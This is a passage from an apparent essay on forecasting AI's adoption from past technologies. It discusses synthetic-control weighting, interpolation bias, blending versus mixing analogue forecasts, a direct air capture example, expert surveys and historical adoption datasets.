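Every analogue search needs a definition of similarity, much as a synthetic control needs attribute weights. The 2014 El Niño post gave the latest month a weight of 0.13 and the month a year earlier a weight of 0.02, based on past correlations between temperatures at different times. Recent work uses machine learning to set a weight for each point on a map.

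*AI-informed model-analogs for understanding subseasonal-to-seasonal jet stream and North American temperature predictability* (2025) trains a neural network to compare pairs of simulated weather maps. The network multiplies both maps by a grid of adjustable weights, called a mask, and uses the weighted difference to predict how far apart the two states will be in a chosen region some weeks later. Training increases the weights in places where initial differences lead to later ones. The weights must average 1, so increasing the weight on one area means reducing it elsewhere. This is the same idea as choosing V by how well the composite predicts the validation years, except that the network learns from a large library of pairs.

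*Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework* (2025) applies a learned mask to forecasts several years ahead. It also requires an analogue to match over two years instead of at one moment, to avoid chance matches between states that were heading in different directions. For seasonal forecasts, however, Acosta Navarro and colleagues found that matching a single month worked best, while earlier studies that forecast further ahead did better with longer averages. Longer forecasts therefore tend to need longer matching windows, which suggests that a four-year window is too short for a ten-year forecast of AI.

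Technology forecasters have too few cases to learn a mask. Ten technologies make only 45 pairs, and each technology appears in nine of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Forecasters can still judge attributes by whether they predict later divergence, but they would have to choose two or three attributes in advance.

### Checking forecasts against simple rules

Climate forecasters know how much to trust analogues because they have tested them hundreds of times. The soil moisture study alone had 252 starting months. For each forecast before 1998, van den Dool and colleagues left the target year out of the archive, and they defined "normal" by the years 1951 to 1980 so that the definition could not leak information about the target. Van den Dool still lists tuning and overfitting among the dangers of hindcasts, and he mentions the alternative of issuing real forecasts and waiting 25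 or 50 years.

Forecasters also compare each method with rules that require no skill, such as *climatology*, which always predicts the normal value for the season, and *persistence*, which predicts that current conditions will continue. In *Stochastic ensemble climate forecast with an analogue model*, Yiou and Déandreis (2019) forecast European temperatures by moving day by day through randomly chosen analogues. Their forecasts, each made of 100 such paths, beat both rules at every range from 5 to 80 days. The method could not outperform physical weather models, so they propose it as a tougher benchmark for other methods.

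Technology forecasters can use similar baselines with little extra work. The plain average of all donors at the same age corresponds to climatology, and extending AI's current growth along a simple curve corresponds to persistence. If a weighted composite can't beat both in hindcasts of earlier products, the weighting doesn't improve the forecasts.

Forecasters can also test whether a series contains any pattern for analogues to find. In *Contraction versus Recurrence*, Popovich (2026) makes analogue forecasts for a series and for scrambled copies that keep its overall rhythm but destroy any finer order. The series passes if the errors on the copies are more than twice as large as those on the original. Data from a chaotic laser passed with a ratio of 3.9, but 3,330 months of sunspot counts failed with 1.2, even though a standard estimate gave the sunspot series only about two dimensions.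 Generative AI's monthly record is too short for this kind of test.

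## Can the attributes of different technologies be averaged?

Seasonal forecasters can average past states of the ocean because the changes they predict are close to linear. Technologies may not behave this way. Averaging a $100 product with a $900 one gives a composite priced at $500, but a real $500 product might not have spread at the average speed of the other two. If it didn't, the composite matches the target's attributes but predicts the wrong outcome, an error called *interpolation bias*.

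### An exact match with the wrong forecast

The invented composite for AI, with weights of 2/41, 10/41 and 29/41, matches AI's scores exactly. Suppose we want to forecast an index of disputes between governments over the technology, and that the index equals the product of the two scores. Multiplying them is plausible because governments have little to argue about if a technology hardly spreads or if they leave it to private firms.

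| | Weight | Speed of spread | State control | Outcome (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2/41 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10/41 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Internet | 29/41 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Composite | | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| AI | | 6 | 4 | 24 |

The composite's forecast is (2 × 6 + 10 × 10 + 29 × 16)/41, or about 14, but the true value is 24. No other weights would fix this, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest donor outcome, which is 16.

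When the outcome is a product and the match is exact, the error has a simple formula. With $s_j$ for donor $j$'s speed and $c_j$ for its state control, the composite misses by

$$\sum_j w_j\,(s_j-6)(c_j-4)=\frac{2\times4-10\times30-29\times4}{41}\approx-10$$

Nuclear weapons account for about 7 of the 10 points of error, despite having less than a quarter of the weight. They spread much more slowly than AI and are much more tightly controlled, so their two scores are far from AI's in opposite directions. If every donor were within one point of AI on both scores, the error could not exceed 1.

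Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the error of any weighted average into two parts. If $f$ is the rule that turns attributes into outcomes, then

$$f(x_1)-\sum_j w_jf(x_j)=\underbrace{f(x_1)-f\Big(\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)}_{\text{extrapolation bias}}+\underbrace{f\Big(\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)-\sum_j w_jf(x_j)}_{\text{interpolation bias}}$$

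Extrapolation bias comes from failing to match the target's attributes, and interpolation bias comes from averaging. An exact match removes extrapolation bias, but only a linear $f$ guarantees that interpolation bias is zero. In the example, the composite matches AI on both attributes, so its whole error is interpolation bias. Using the internet alone gives a forecast of 16, an error of 8 that is all extrapolation bias. This forecast is slightly more accurate than the composite's, even though the internet matches AI on neither attribute.

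### Changing the scale

Taking logs of the scores and the outcome makes the rule additive, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. Any blend that matches AI's log scores then has the right log outcome. But no permitted blend matches them, because AI lies outside the triangle formed by the three donors on the log scale, although it was inside on the original scale.

The closest permitted blend is about 0.25 nuclear weapons and 0.75 internet. On the ordinary scale, it scores 4.8 for speed and 3.0 for state control, and its forecast is still only about 14. But the log scale lets the forecaster see the problem in advance, because the composite doesn't match AI. Allowing negative weights would solve it, since −0.70 electricity, 0.61 nuclear weapons and 1.10 internet give exactly 24. However, this solution requires knowing that the outcome is a product, which a forecaster with ten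 past technologies wouldn't know.

Compound growth has the opposite effect and makes the composite's forecast too high. If one donor grows by 10% a year and another by 50%, after ten years the first is 2.6 times its original size and the second 58 times. The average of these multiples is 30, but a technology growing by 30% a year would be only 14 times its original size. Averaging the logs of the multiples and converting back gives 12, which is much closer to 14.

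Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023), in *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, examined this problem in medicine, where researchers often assume that a patient's attributes have additive effects on the logarithm of survival time. They show that a composite patient who matches a real one perfectly will generally have too long an expected survival. Working in logs gives the right average for log survival, but converting back to years introduces a new bias. Random shocks partly cancel out in a composite, and on the original scale an average depends on how large the shocks are. If the shocks to log outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the converted forecast is on average the true mean multiplied by

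$$\exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_j w_j^2\Big)\right)$$

For a blend of 0.6 internet and 0.4 personal computer, this makes the forecast 6% too low if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 21% too low if it is 1. A forecaster who knows $\sigma$ can correct the error, but estimating $\sigma$ for technologies would require a good set of comparable cases.

### Using closer donors

Another remedy is to average only donors that resemble the target, because most smooth curves look nearly straight over a short enough stretch. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) describes a method that discards every donor beyond a set distance from the target, called the caliper, and then fits a synthetic control to the rest. In the invented example, a caliper of three points would leave only the internet. Past technologies vary so much that a strict caliper could leave one donor or none.

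If the close donors all lie on one side of the target, matching it with them alone requires a negative weight. *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (Tian, 2023) gives an example with an S-shaped outcome that levels off at 5. The target has an attribute value of 5, and three donors have values of 1, 6 and 7. The standard method, which doesn't allow negative weights, can match the target only by giving some weight to the donor at 1. Combining that donor with the one at 6 gives a forecast error of about 0.5. A weight of 2 on the donor at 6 and −1 on the donor at 7 also matches the target, with an error of only about 0.2. Extrapolating a short way from close donors is more accurate here than interpolating between donors that are far apart.

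Tian's method allows negative weights, penalises distant donors much as the penalised estimator does, and also penalises concentrating the weight on a few donors. In simulations with a curved outcome, 25 donors and 15 periods of history, it reduced the average bias from 1.99 to 0.92. Two other methods that also allowed negative weights in these simulations did almost as well, at 0.94 and 0.97, and the reduction was just as large when the outcome was linear. Most of the gain in these simulations therefore came from allowing negative weights, and only a little from the way the method handles curvature. Tian's proof that the bias eventually disappears also requires the donor pool to grow so much faster than the history that it comes to include donors nearly identical to the target.

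Kellogg and colleagues tested averaging on real data by treating 13 Spanish regions other than the Basque Country as targets. They fitted weights to data from the 1960s and forecast output per person from 1970 to 1997. The typical error was $289 per person for the standard synthetic control, $496 for matching to the nearest regions, and $261 for a mixture of the two. Averaging was more accurate than matching overall, although matching was more accurate in some regions, including Valencia and Asturias.

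A close fit did not reliably predict an accurate forecast. The synthetic control fitted Andalusia and Cantabria best, but the later error was $501 in Andalusia and $116 in Cantabria. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that interpolation bias is a likely reason for large errors after a good fit, though events particular to one region could also cause them. Past technologies have much less in common than regions of one country, so averaging them is riskier.

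### When averaging is legitimate

Averaging states or regions has a justification that doesn't require individual behaviour to be linear. Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, treat each state as a mixture of different types of people. A state's smoking rate is then

$$\text{rate in state } j=\sum_s(\text{rate among people of type } s)\times(\text{share of type } s\text{ in state } j)$$

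A state's smoking rate is linear in the shares of each type of person, however complicated the reasons each type smokes. Suppose that 80% of young households and 20% of older ones adopt a product. A state where 10% of households are young has 26% adoption, and one where 50% are young has 50%. An equal blend of the two states has 30% young households and 38% adoption, the same rate as a real state with 30% young households.

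This argument also affects which attributes are suitable for matching. The percentage of young adults is suitable, but average age may not be, because two states with the same average can have very different mixtures of people. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, adding unsuitable attributes raised the forecast error from 0.14 to 0.24. The fit to past data was as good as before, so a researcher would have had no warning. In the same simulations, the method could forecast group averages but failed on group medians, because the median of a mixture isn't the weighted average of the medians.

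The argument holds only if people of the same type behave alike in every state, the shares that distinguish the states stay constant over time, and there are at least as many donors as types that distinguish them. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (2021) gives a similar condition for attributes, which must affect the outcome in the same way for the target and every donor with nonzero weight.

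Averaging suits technologies less well than states. California contains people much like those in Utah and others much like those in Nevada, but a technology's cost and complexity don't represent shares of a population, and the same household may respond quite differently to a refrigerator and to the internet. The closest equivalent would be to divide AI by use. If 70% of spending on AI went to uses that spread as the internet did and 30% to uses that spread as industrial machinery did, total spending would follow a 70–30 blend of the two. This requires each use to develop independently, but one AI model often serves many uses, and an improvement made for one can speed up the others.

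A less than perfect mixture may still be good enough. Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2023), in *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control*, prove that

$$|\text{error}|\le \ell\times W$$

where $W$ measures how far the blended population is from the target's real one, and $\ell$ is the most that a person's expected outcome can change per unit change in their characteristics. If the target is almost a mixture of the donors, the error is therefore small. This is the best theoretical support for treating additivity as an approximation. But Nazaret and colleagues could use census data to estimate $W$ for California, and no equivalent data exist for the "population" that makes up a technology.

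Without the population argument, there is no special reason to combine donors by averaging. *Non-parametric identifiability and sensitivity analysis of synthetic control models* (2023) discusses proofs that the target's outcome can be recovered as some function of the donors' outcomes even when the target and donors aren't mixtures of smaller units. That function need not be a weighted average, and learning an unknown function takes far more data than choosing a few weights.

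### Could AI behave like neither parent?

Two attributes *interact* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The product rule is an extreme case, because state control has no effect if speed is zero. Ease of copying and military decisiveness may be a real example. Nuclear weapons are militarily decisive, but making them requires scarce material and large plants, which governments can try to control. Ordinary software is easy to copy, but governments have seldom had a strong reason to stop it spreading. If a technology had both properties, governments would have a strong reason to control it but few ways to do so.

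A blend of nuclear weapons and software would predict a moderate level of control of AI. The real outcome might be much tighter restrictions than software has ever faced, or the spread of a decisive weapon to many countries, and either would be far from the average. This argument rests on two familiar cases and doesn't show how often such combinations produce surprises.

The practical argument for additivity is that there are too few technologies to estimate anything else. Six attributes have 15 possible pairwise interactions, which can't all be estimated from ten past technologies. A forecaster who includes interactions must therefore choose them by judgement, and could easily justify almost any forecast. An additive rule is at least simple enough to test, and its errors may be tolerable if the donors are reasonably close to the target.

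### Evidence from 112 technologies

The broadest evidence on whether attributes predict how technologies spread comes from Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They began with 5,990 national adoption records from the HATCH dataset and fitted each with a logistic curve,

$$f(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the final level, $t_0$ the midpoint and $k$ the steepness, their measure of speed. They kept 1,750 records, covering 112 technologies, in which the curve fitted closely and $k$ was between 0 and 1. The results therefore describe technologies that followed a clear S-curve, and they concern speed, not the final level of adoption.

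Steepness is easier to understand as *growth duration*, the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. The curve reaches 10% of that level $\ln 9/k$ years before its midpoint and 90% the same number of years after it. The duration is therefore $2\ln 9/k$, or about $4.4/k$, years. The median $k$ of 0.16 corresponds to 27.5 years.

Launch year was the best single predictor of $k$, which was about 0.002 higher for each year later that a technology was first commercialised. Median $k$ rose from 0.10 for the oldest technology (1743) to 0.61 for the newest (2011), and the median growth duration fell from 44 years to 7.2. Launch year explained 27% of the variation across all records, but only 18% when Greene and colleagues used one median per technology. The second figure is more relevant to a composite of technologies, because the first counts each technology once for every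 country with a usable record.

Technologies also spread faster when their units were cheaper, when they used less material per dollar of value, and when their lifetimes were shorter. Each of these attributes explained about 7% of the variation across records. A tenfold higher unit price was associated with a $k$ about 0.02 lower, roughly the same difference as launching a decade earlier. The next table gives the medians for three attributes that Greene and colleagues sorted into categories.

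| Attribute | Category | Median k | Growth duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simple | 0.19 | 23 years |
| | Design-intensive | 0.15 | 29 years |
| | Complex | 0.12 | 37 years |
| Customisation | Standardised | 0.19 | 23 years |
| | Mass-customised | 0.19 | 23 years |
| | Customised | 0.11 | 40 years |
| Adopters | Individuals | 0.22 | 20 years |
| | Firms | 0.16 | 27 years |
| | Both | 0.12 | 37 years |

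Some attributes have a curved relationship with how fast a technology spreads. Speed rose more steeply with launch year among the newest technologies. Higher unit prices and heavier use of materials went with slower growth up to a point, then with faster growth. A blend of a very cheap donor and a very expensive one could therefore match a mid-priced target on price and still predict too fast a spread.

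Greene and colleagues tested whether two technology attributes, complexity and customisation, interact, and found no significant effect on speed. This is mild support for additivity, but they tested only one pair out of dozens. The result also depends on how speed is measured, because attributes that don't interact in their effect on steepness, $k$, can still interact in their effect on growth duration. Suppose that complexity and customisation each lower $k$ by 0.05 from a starting value of 0.20, whether or not the other is present. Either one alone lengthens the growth duration from 22 years to 29, but both together lengthen it to 44, which is 22 extra years instead of the 15 that adding the separate effects would give.

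The adopter results suggest that some attributes interact. Among technologies bought mainly by firms, unit price, material use and lifetime had no significant association with speed, although this could partly reflect the smaller sample. Technologies bought by both firms and individuals spread more slowly than those bought by either group alone, whereas averaging the two groups would predict a speed in between. Greene and colleagues had expected these technologies to spread fastest because they have two markets. There are only 19 of them, so their slow speed may be due to something else they share, such as age or size. Generative AI is also bought by both firms and individuals.

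The estimated effect of one attribute can also change when another is held constant. Individuals adopted technologies faster than firms did overall, but more slowly once Greene and colleagues held unit price constant. This reversal could arise because individuals buy cheaper things, even if adopter type and price don't interact. Either way, a composite matched on adopter type but not on price could get the direction of the effect wrong.

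No combination of attributes that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. At 32%, the typical prediction error would still be about 82% as large as the error from always predicting the average speed. Their models were linear and used at most one categorical attribute at a time, so nonlinear effects and interactions might account for some of the remaining 68%. The rest would come from circumstances that no list of attributes includes, and a composite that matched AI on every attribute in the study would still miss them.

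## Should analogues be blended into one path or kept as separate possibilities?

Every composite so far has combined several past technologies into a single path. This *blending* makes sense if AI will behave partly like each of them. If a forecaster instead thinks AI will closely follow one analogue but doesn't know which, *mixing* is more suitable, because it keeps the paths separate and gives each analogue a probability of being the right one. A blend and a mixture with the same analogues, weights and average can still describe very different futures.

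### Averaging quantiles or probabilities

Statisticians face the same choice when they combine the forecasts of several experts. Suppose each analogue $i$ comes with a range of uncertainty. Let $F_i(x)$ be the probability it gives to an outcome of $x$ or less, and let $Q_i(\theta)$ be its quantile function, so that $Q_i(0.5)$ is its median and $Q_i(0.9)$ its 90th percentile. Then

$$\text{mixing:}\quad F(x)=\sum_i p_i\,F_i(x)\qquad\qquad\text{blending:}\quad Q(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(\theta)$$

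Mixing averages the analogues' probabilities for each outcome, weighting analogue $i$ by the probability $p_i$ that it is the right one. Blending averages their quantiles, so the blend's median is the average of the analogues' medians, and the same is true of every other percentile.

Suppose one analogue predicts that 20% of households will adopt a technology and another, weighted equally, predicts 80%. Each forecast is a normal distribution centred on its prediction, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

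| | Blending | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 5 points | about 30 points |
| Chance that adoption is between 40% and 60% | 95% | about 1 in 30,000 |
| Chance that adoption exceeds 60% | 2% | 50% |

The mixture is so wide because its variance has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}=\sum_i p_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i p_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2=25+900$$

The 25 is the uncertainty within each analogue, and the 900 is the disagreement between them, which blending discards. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives the lower variance.

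Averaging quantiles is also the most cautious way to blend. It pairs a high outcome under one analogue with a high outcome under the other, as though their errors moved together. If the errors were independent, the blend's standard deviation would be only 3.5 points.

A mixture is harder to summarise because a tiny change of opinion can move its median a long way. The median is about 30% if the lower analogue has a probability of 51%, and about 70% if the higher one does. Reporting the two clusters and their probabilities is more informative than reporting the median.

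### What the disagreement means

Researchers who combine epidemic models regularly face this choice. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that it should depend on why the forecasts differ. If each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the differences are sampling error, which averaging quantiles rightly cancels. If the forecasts describe alternative futures, the differences are real uncertainty and the combined forecast should keep them. They recommend this reasoning when nobody can test the methods against outcomes in time. Forecasting AI ten years ahead is such a case.

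The path of each past technology is a forecast conditional on AI following that technology. If exactly one of the analogues is right and the probabilities assigned to them are sound, mixing the paths gives the correct distribution by the ordinary rules of probability. The standard objection is that mixing makes forecasts too wide. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Howerton and colleagues cite proofs that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is itself well calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. Those proofs don't cover this case, because a conditional path isn't a calibrated forecast of AI. The objection is stronger when two analogues are both rough guides to the same process.

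Tests on real forecasts have given mixed results for averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that it did better for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites later work in which averaging quantiles also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 studies of expert judgement, and in 28 of them a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were accurate. When experts were weighted by past performance instead, the same test would reject the forecasts in only three studies.

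Forecast length may explain part of the conflict. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that simple mixtures of short-term epidemic forecasts tend to be too wide. For longer-term forecasts of COVID-19, where individual models were more often overconfident, a mixture that trimmed extreme values performed best. Decade-long technology forecasts probably resemble the longer-term ones, though the evidence comes from a single disease.

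*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a family of averages between the two and uses data to choose among them. That choice requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which a forecaster of AI doesn't have.

### Averaging curves or dates

A forecaster who wants a single path still has to decide what to average. For example, two technologies might follow logistic adoption curves with the same steepness, $k=0.5$, but one reaches half of all households in year 5 and the other in year 25. In year 10, the early technology has reached 92% of households and the late one less than 0.1%. Averaging the two curves gives 46% adoption in year 10, while averaging their midpoints gives a curve centred on year 15, with 8% adoption in year 10.

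The average of the curves also differs in shape from the curve centred on year 15. It rises to nearly 50%, stays almost flat from year 12 to year 18, and then rises again. It takes more than 25 years to go from 10% to 90%, whereas the curve centred on year 15 and each of the original technologies take about 9 years.

Choosing whether to average adoption curves or their midpoints is again a choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. An adoption curve gives the share of eventual users who have adopted by each date, so it is a cumulative distribution of adoption dates. Averaging the curves averages the shares at each date, which are probabilities. If the curves are equally steep, averaging their midpoints averages the dates at which they reach each share, which are quantiles.

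If AI has an even chance of following either curve, 46% is the correct expected value for year 10, although actual adoption would be either 92% or almost nothing. If half the market follows each curve, 46% is also a realistic level of adoption. For example, households might take up a technology early and firms 20 years later, and total adoption would then actually pause in the middle.

The 8% figure is right if there is one market with one take-off and several influences jointly determine its date. Free access might bring the date forward, while the need to reorganise workplaces pushes it back. Averaging the midpoints assumes that the effects of these influences, measured in years, add together. Averaging is also appropriate if year 5 and year 25 are two poor estimates of the same date.

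A standard synthetic control averages the donors' curves, applying its weights to their outcomes at each age. A forecaster who expects a single take-off but uses two donors that took off at very different times will therefore get a plateau that appears in neither donor's curve. Averaging the take-off dates avoids the plateau but still leaves out the possibility that AI will follow one donor alone.

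### How new data change the forecast

Mixing and blending also learn from new data in different ways. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities in a mixture:

$$p_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{p_i\,L_i}{\sum_j p_j\,L_j}$$

Here $L_i$ is the likelihood of the new data if analogue $i$ is right. A blend doesn't assign each analogue a probability of being right, so the forecaster refits its weights to the record that includes the new data.

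The two invented technologies described earlier start alike but level off at 90% and 30% of households. They reach 9.8% and 8.1% at age four, and 74% and 28% at age ten. Suppose a survey finds AI at 8.9% at age four, halfway between them, and the forecaster uses only this figure. Starting from even odds, both methods give the two technologies equal weights and produce an average forecast of 51% for age ten.

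Suppose random error had pushed the survey result up by one point, to 9.9%. The best-fitting blend would put all its weight on the technology with the high ceiling, and the forecast would jump to 74%. In the mixture, if the survey has a standard error of two points, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the high ceiling only from 50% to 61%, and the average forecast rises to 56%. The mixture accounts for the survey's noise, while a least-squares blend treats the figure as exact. This is a considerable advantage for mixing when there are four years of data on AI.

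When none of the analogues is right, a mixture can still put nearly all its probability on one of them. By age seven, the high-ceiling technology has reached 38% and the low-ceiling one 21%. If AI is at 31%, the same calculation from even odds gives the high ceiling a probability above 99%, even though the result is more than three standard errors below that curve. A blend would put about 59% of the weight on the high ceiling and 41% on the low one, which better describes a technology that falls between them. A forecaster can guard against this problem by adding the blend to the mixture as another candidate, along with a "none of these" candidate that allows a wide range of outcomes.

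A forecaster also can't use the donor weights from a synthetic control as starting probabilities. The weight of 0.24 on nuclear weapons in the invented AI composite doesn't mean AI has a 24% chance of following their history. Synthetic controls also give most donors a weight of exactly zero. If a donor started with a probability of zero, no evidence could raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the likelihood.

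### Direct air capture

The closest real example of forecasting from several analogues is a forecast for direct air capture, a family of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Facilities worldwide captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while many companies aim for a billion tonnes a year by 2050.

Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026) modelled the growth of direct air capture separately under three analogues in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*. Liquefied natural gas was the slow case. Ammonia production was the middle case, chosen partly because it resembles plants that capture carbon with liquid solvents. Wind power was the fast case and the closer match for modular plants that use solid materials. For each analogue, they ran 1,000 simulations of an S-shaped curve, with randomly drawn values for capacity in 2030, growth rate and eventual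 demand. They then repeated the simulations assuming much stronger policy support, including ten times the capacity in 2030.

| Analogue | Central growth rate per year | Median capture in 2050 (million tonnes a year) | Median with stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 4% | 20 | 180 |
| Ammonia | 11% | 70 | 600 |
| Wind power | 20% | 250 | 1,600 |

The arithmetic mean of the first three medians is 113 million tonnes, and their geometric mean is 70 million. The geometric mean averages on a logarithmic scale, which for compound growth is close to averaging the growth rates. Neither mean gives much idea of the range of possibilities.

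Zurbriggen and colleagues, who describe their work as a what-if experiment, keep the three cases separate and don't say how likely each one is. Capture of 125 million tonnes is the 95th percentile under ammonia, below the median under wind, and practically out of reach under natural gas. If the cases are combined into a mixture with a probability of one third each, the chance of exceeding 125 million tonnes is between 18% and 35%. The chance of reaching a billion tonnes without stronger policy is a little under 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the wind case.

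Blending is appropriate for part of the uncertainty. If companies build both solvent and modular plants, total capture will be the sum of the two, and each could follow its own analogue. Mixing is appropriate for the doubt about whether either comparison holds at all.

Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage*, fed the paths from different analogues into a model of the energy system and the climate. Annual carbon dioxide removal by mid-century ranged from 0.2 billion tonnes for slow analogues such as gas pipelines to 4.9 billion for fast ones such as solar panels. Because the model had to meet the same temperature limit in every case, other cuts had to replace the missing removal when growth was slow. Power generation from fossil fuels without carbon capture was therefore 44% lower in 2050 with the slow analogues than with the fast ones. Averaging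 the analogues into a single path would have hidden how much the energy plan depends on which analogue is used.

The lowest result from Edwards and colleagues, 200 million tonnes, is close to the highest of the three medians that Zurbriggen and colleagues reported for scenarios without stronger policy. The choice of analogues and model can therefore matter as much as the choice between blending and mixing, and even a mixture covers only the possibilities someone includes in it.

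### Surveys that compare AI with past technologies

Mixing requires probabilities, and expert surveys are a possible source. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's first three surveys drew on 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, and on 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

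One question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver modelled on the earthquake scale, to compare AI's impact on society by 2040 with that of past technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average probabilities from April and May 2026. The last row of the table is the remaining probability.

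| Level of impact by 2040 | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: defines an epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, social media, the VCR | 30% | 34.5% |

These figures average the probabilities that different people gave to each level, so they are a mixture. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

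Because the scale is roughly logarithmic, averaging levels gives a very different impression from averaging impacts. The average level is about 8, which suggests that AI will matter about as much as electricity. But if each level means ten times the impact of the one below, the experts' probabilities imply an average impact about 14 times that of a level-8 technology, and four fifths of that comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The geometric and arithmetic means differed in the same way for carbon capture. Reporting the probability of each level avoids having to choose between averages.

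These are still not the probabilities that a composite of technologies needs, because the scale ranks the size of a technology's impact and doesn't describe its path. Silver, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, puts both the internet and electricity at level 8, so a 35% chance of level 8 can't help a forecaster choose between them. He puts both nuclear weapons and the printing press at level 9. The levels may not be separate possibilities either. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards. The panel's organisers will also never score the question, because they consider it inherently subjective.

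Another of the panel's questions shows that blending would discard disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's forecast was 18%. In a mixture of all the experts' forecasts, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and disagreement between experts accounted for 47% of the variance. One form of blending, which takes the median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles, gives a narrower range of 9% to 28%. Murphy and colleagues caution that a mixture isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

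New evidence should also change the probabilities. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. By Bayes' rule, how much a result like this should change the table's probabilities depends on how much more likely it is if AI is heading for level 9 or 10 than if AI is heading for level 8. The same result is weaker evidence about how quickly firms and households will adopt AI.

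### Using both for AI

Some of the usual analogies for AI describe mechanisms that can operate at the same time. Chatbots could spread among consumers as internet services did, while factories and hospitals reorganise as slowly as factories once did around electric motors. Analogues like these are suited to blending into one path, with AI divided by use as described earlier.

Strict government control like that over nuclear weapons would rule out much of this, so it belongs in the forecast as a separate possibility.

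Near-duplicates in the list of possibilities distort a mixture. If a forecaster starts with electricity and the internet at 50% each, then adds smartphones and resets all three to equal probabilities, the total for digital technologies rises from 50% to 67% without any new evidence. A fitted blend is less vulnerable to this, because similar donors tend to share the weight that one of them would have received. Forecasters can avoid most of the double counting by blending similar technologies into groups, then assigning probabilities to the groups.

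Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that AI will spread freely, following the earlier blend of 0.6 internet and 0.4 personal computer to 42% of households at age ten, and a 15% chance that strict control will limit it to 5%. The average is 36%. A three-way blend with a weight of 0.15 on strict control gives the same number, but it loses the 15% chance that hardly any household has the technology, which a mixture of separate paths keeps.

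## Which historical records could serve as donors for AI?

Blending and mixing both need data on how past technologies grew. Researchers have collected thousands of time series of this kind, mainly to study economic growth and low-carbon energy. But few of the technologies covered are plausible precedents for AI, and the series often measure different things.

### Adoption by country

HATCH (Historical Adoption of Technologies), a dataset from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has yearly figures for over 200 technologies, from canals to podcasts. Greene, Nemet and colleagues (2023), in *Technology Adoption*, suggest using it to find historical analogues for new methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Someone forecasting AI would use it in much the same way. A 2026 study of diffusion speed by Greene and colleagues used 5,990 national series, each with at least ten data points,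 covering 130 technologies in 228 countries.

Coverage varies widely across technologies and countries. Forty-two technologies have data for only one country, and the median technology has data for 18. The United States has data for 120 of the 130 technologies, while the median country has data for 23. Anyone who wants many donors from a single country will therefore have to build the composite from American data.

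The study's quality filters, which left 1,750 series on 112 technologies, suit a study of typical S-curves better than a forecast of AI. (One passage of the unedited paper gives 1,555 out of 5,599, but its tables add up to 1,750.) The upper limit of 1 on the steepness $k$ excludes any series that went from 10% to 90% of its final level in less than 4.4 years. Requiring a close logistic fit tends to exclude technologies that levelled off and then grew again. The unfiltered series are therefore a better source for a forecaster who thinks AI might spread exceptionally fast, or grow again after levelling off.

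Economists have used an older dataset, CHAT, for similar work. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *The CHAT Dataset*, sort most of its 104 technologies into eight sectors. Health care accounts for 44 of them, including hip replacements and CT scanners. Only three of the 104 (electricity, computers and the internet) count as general-purpose technologies, meaning ones with uses throughout the economy.

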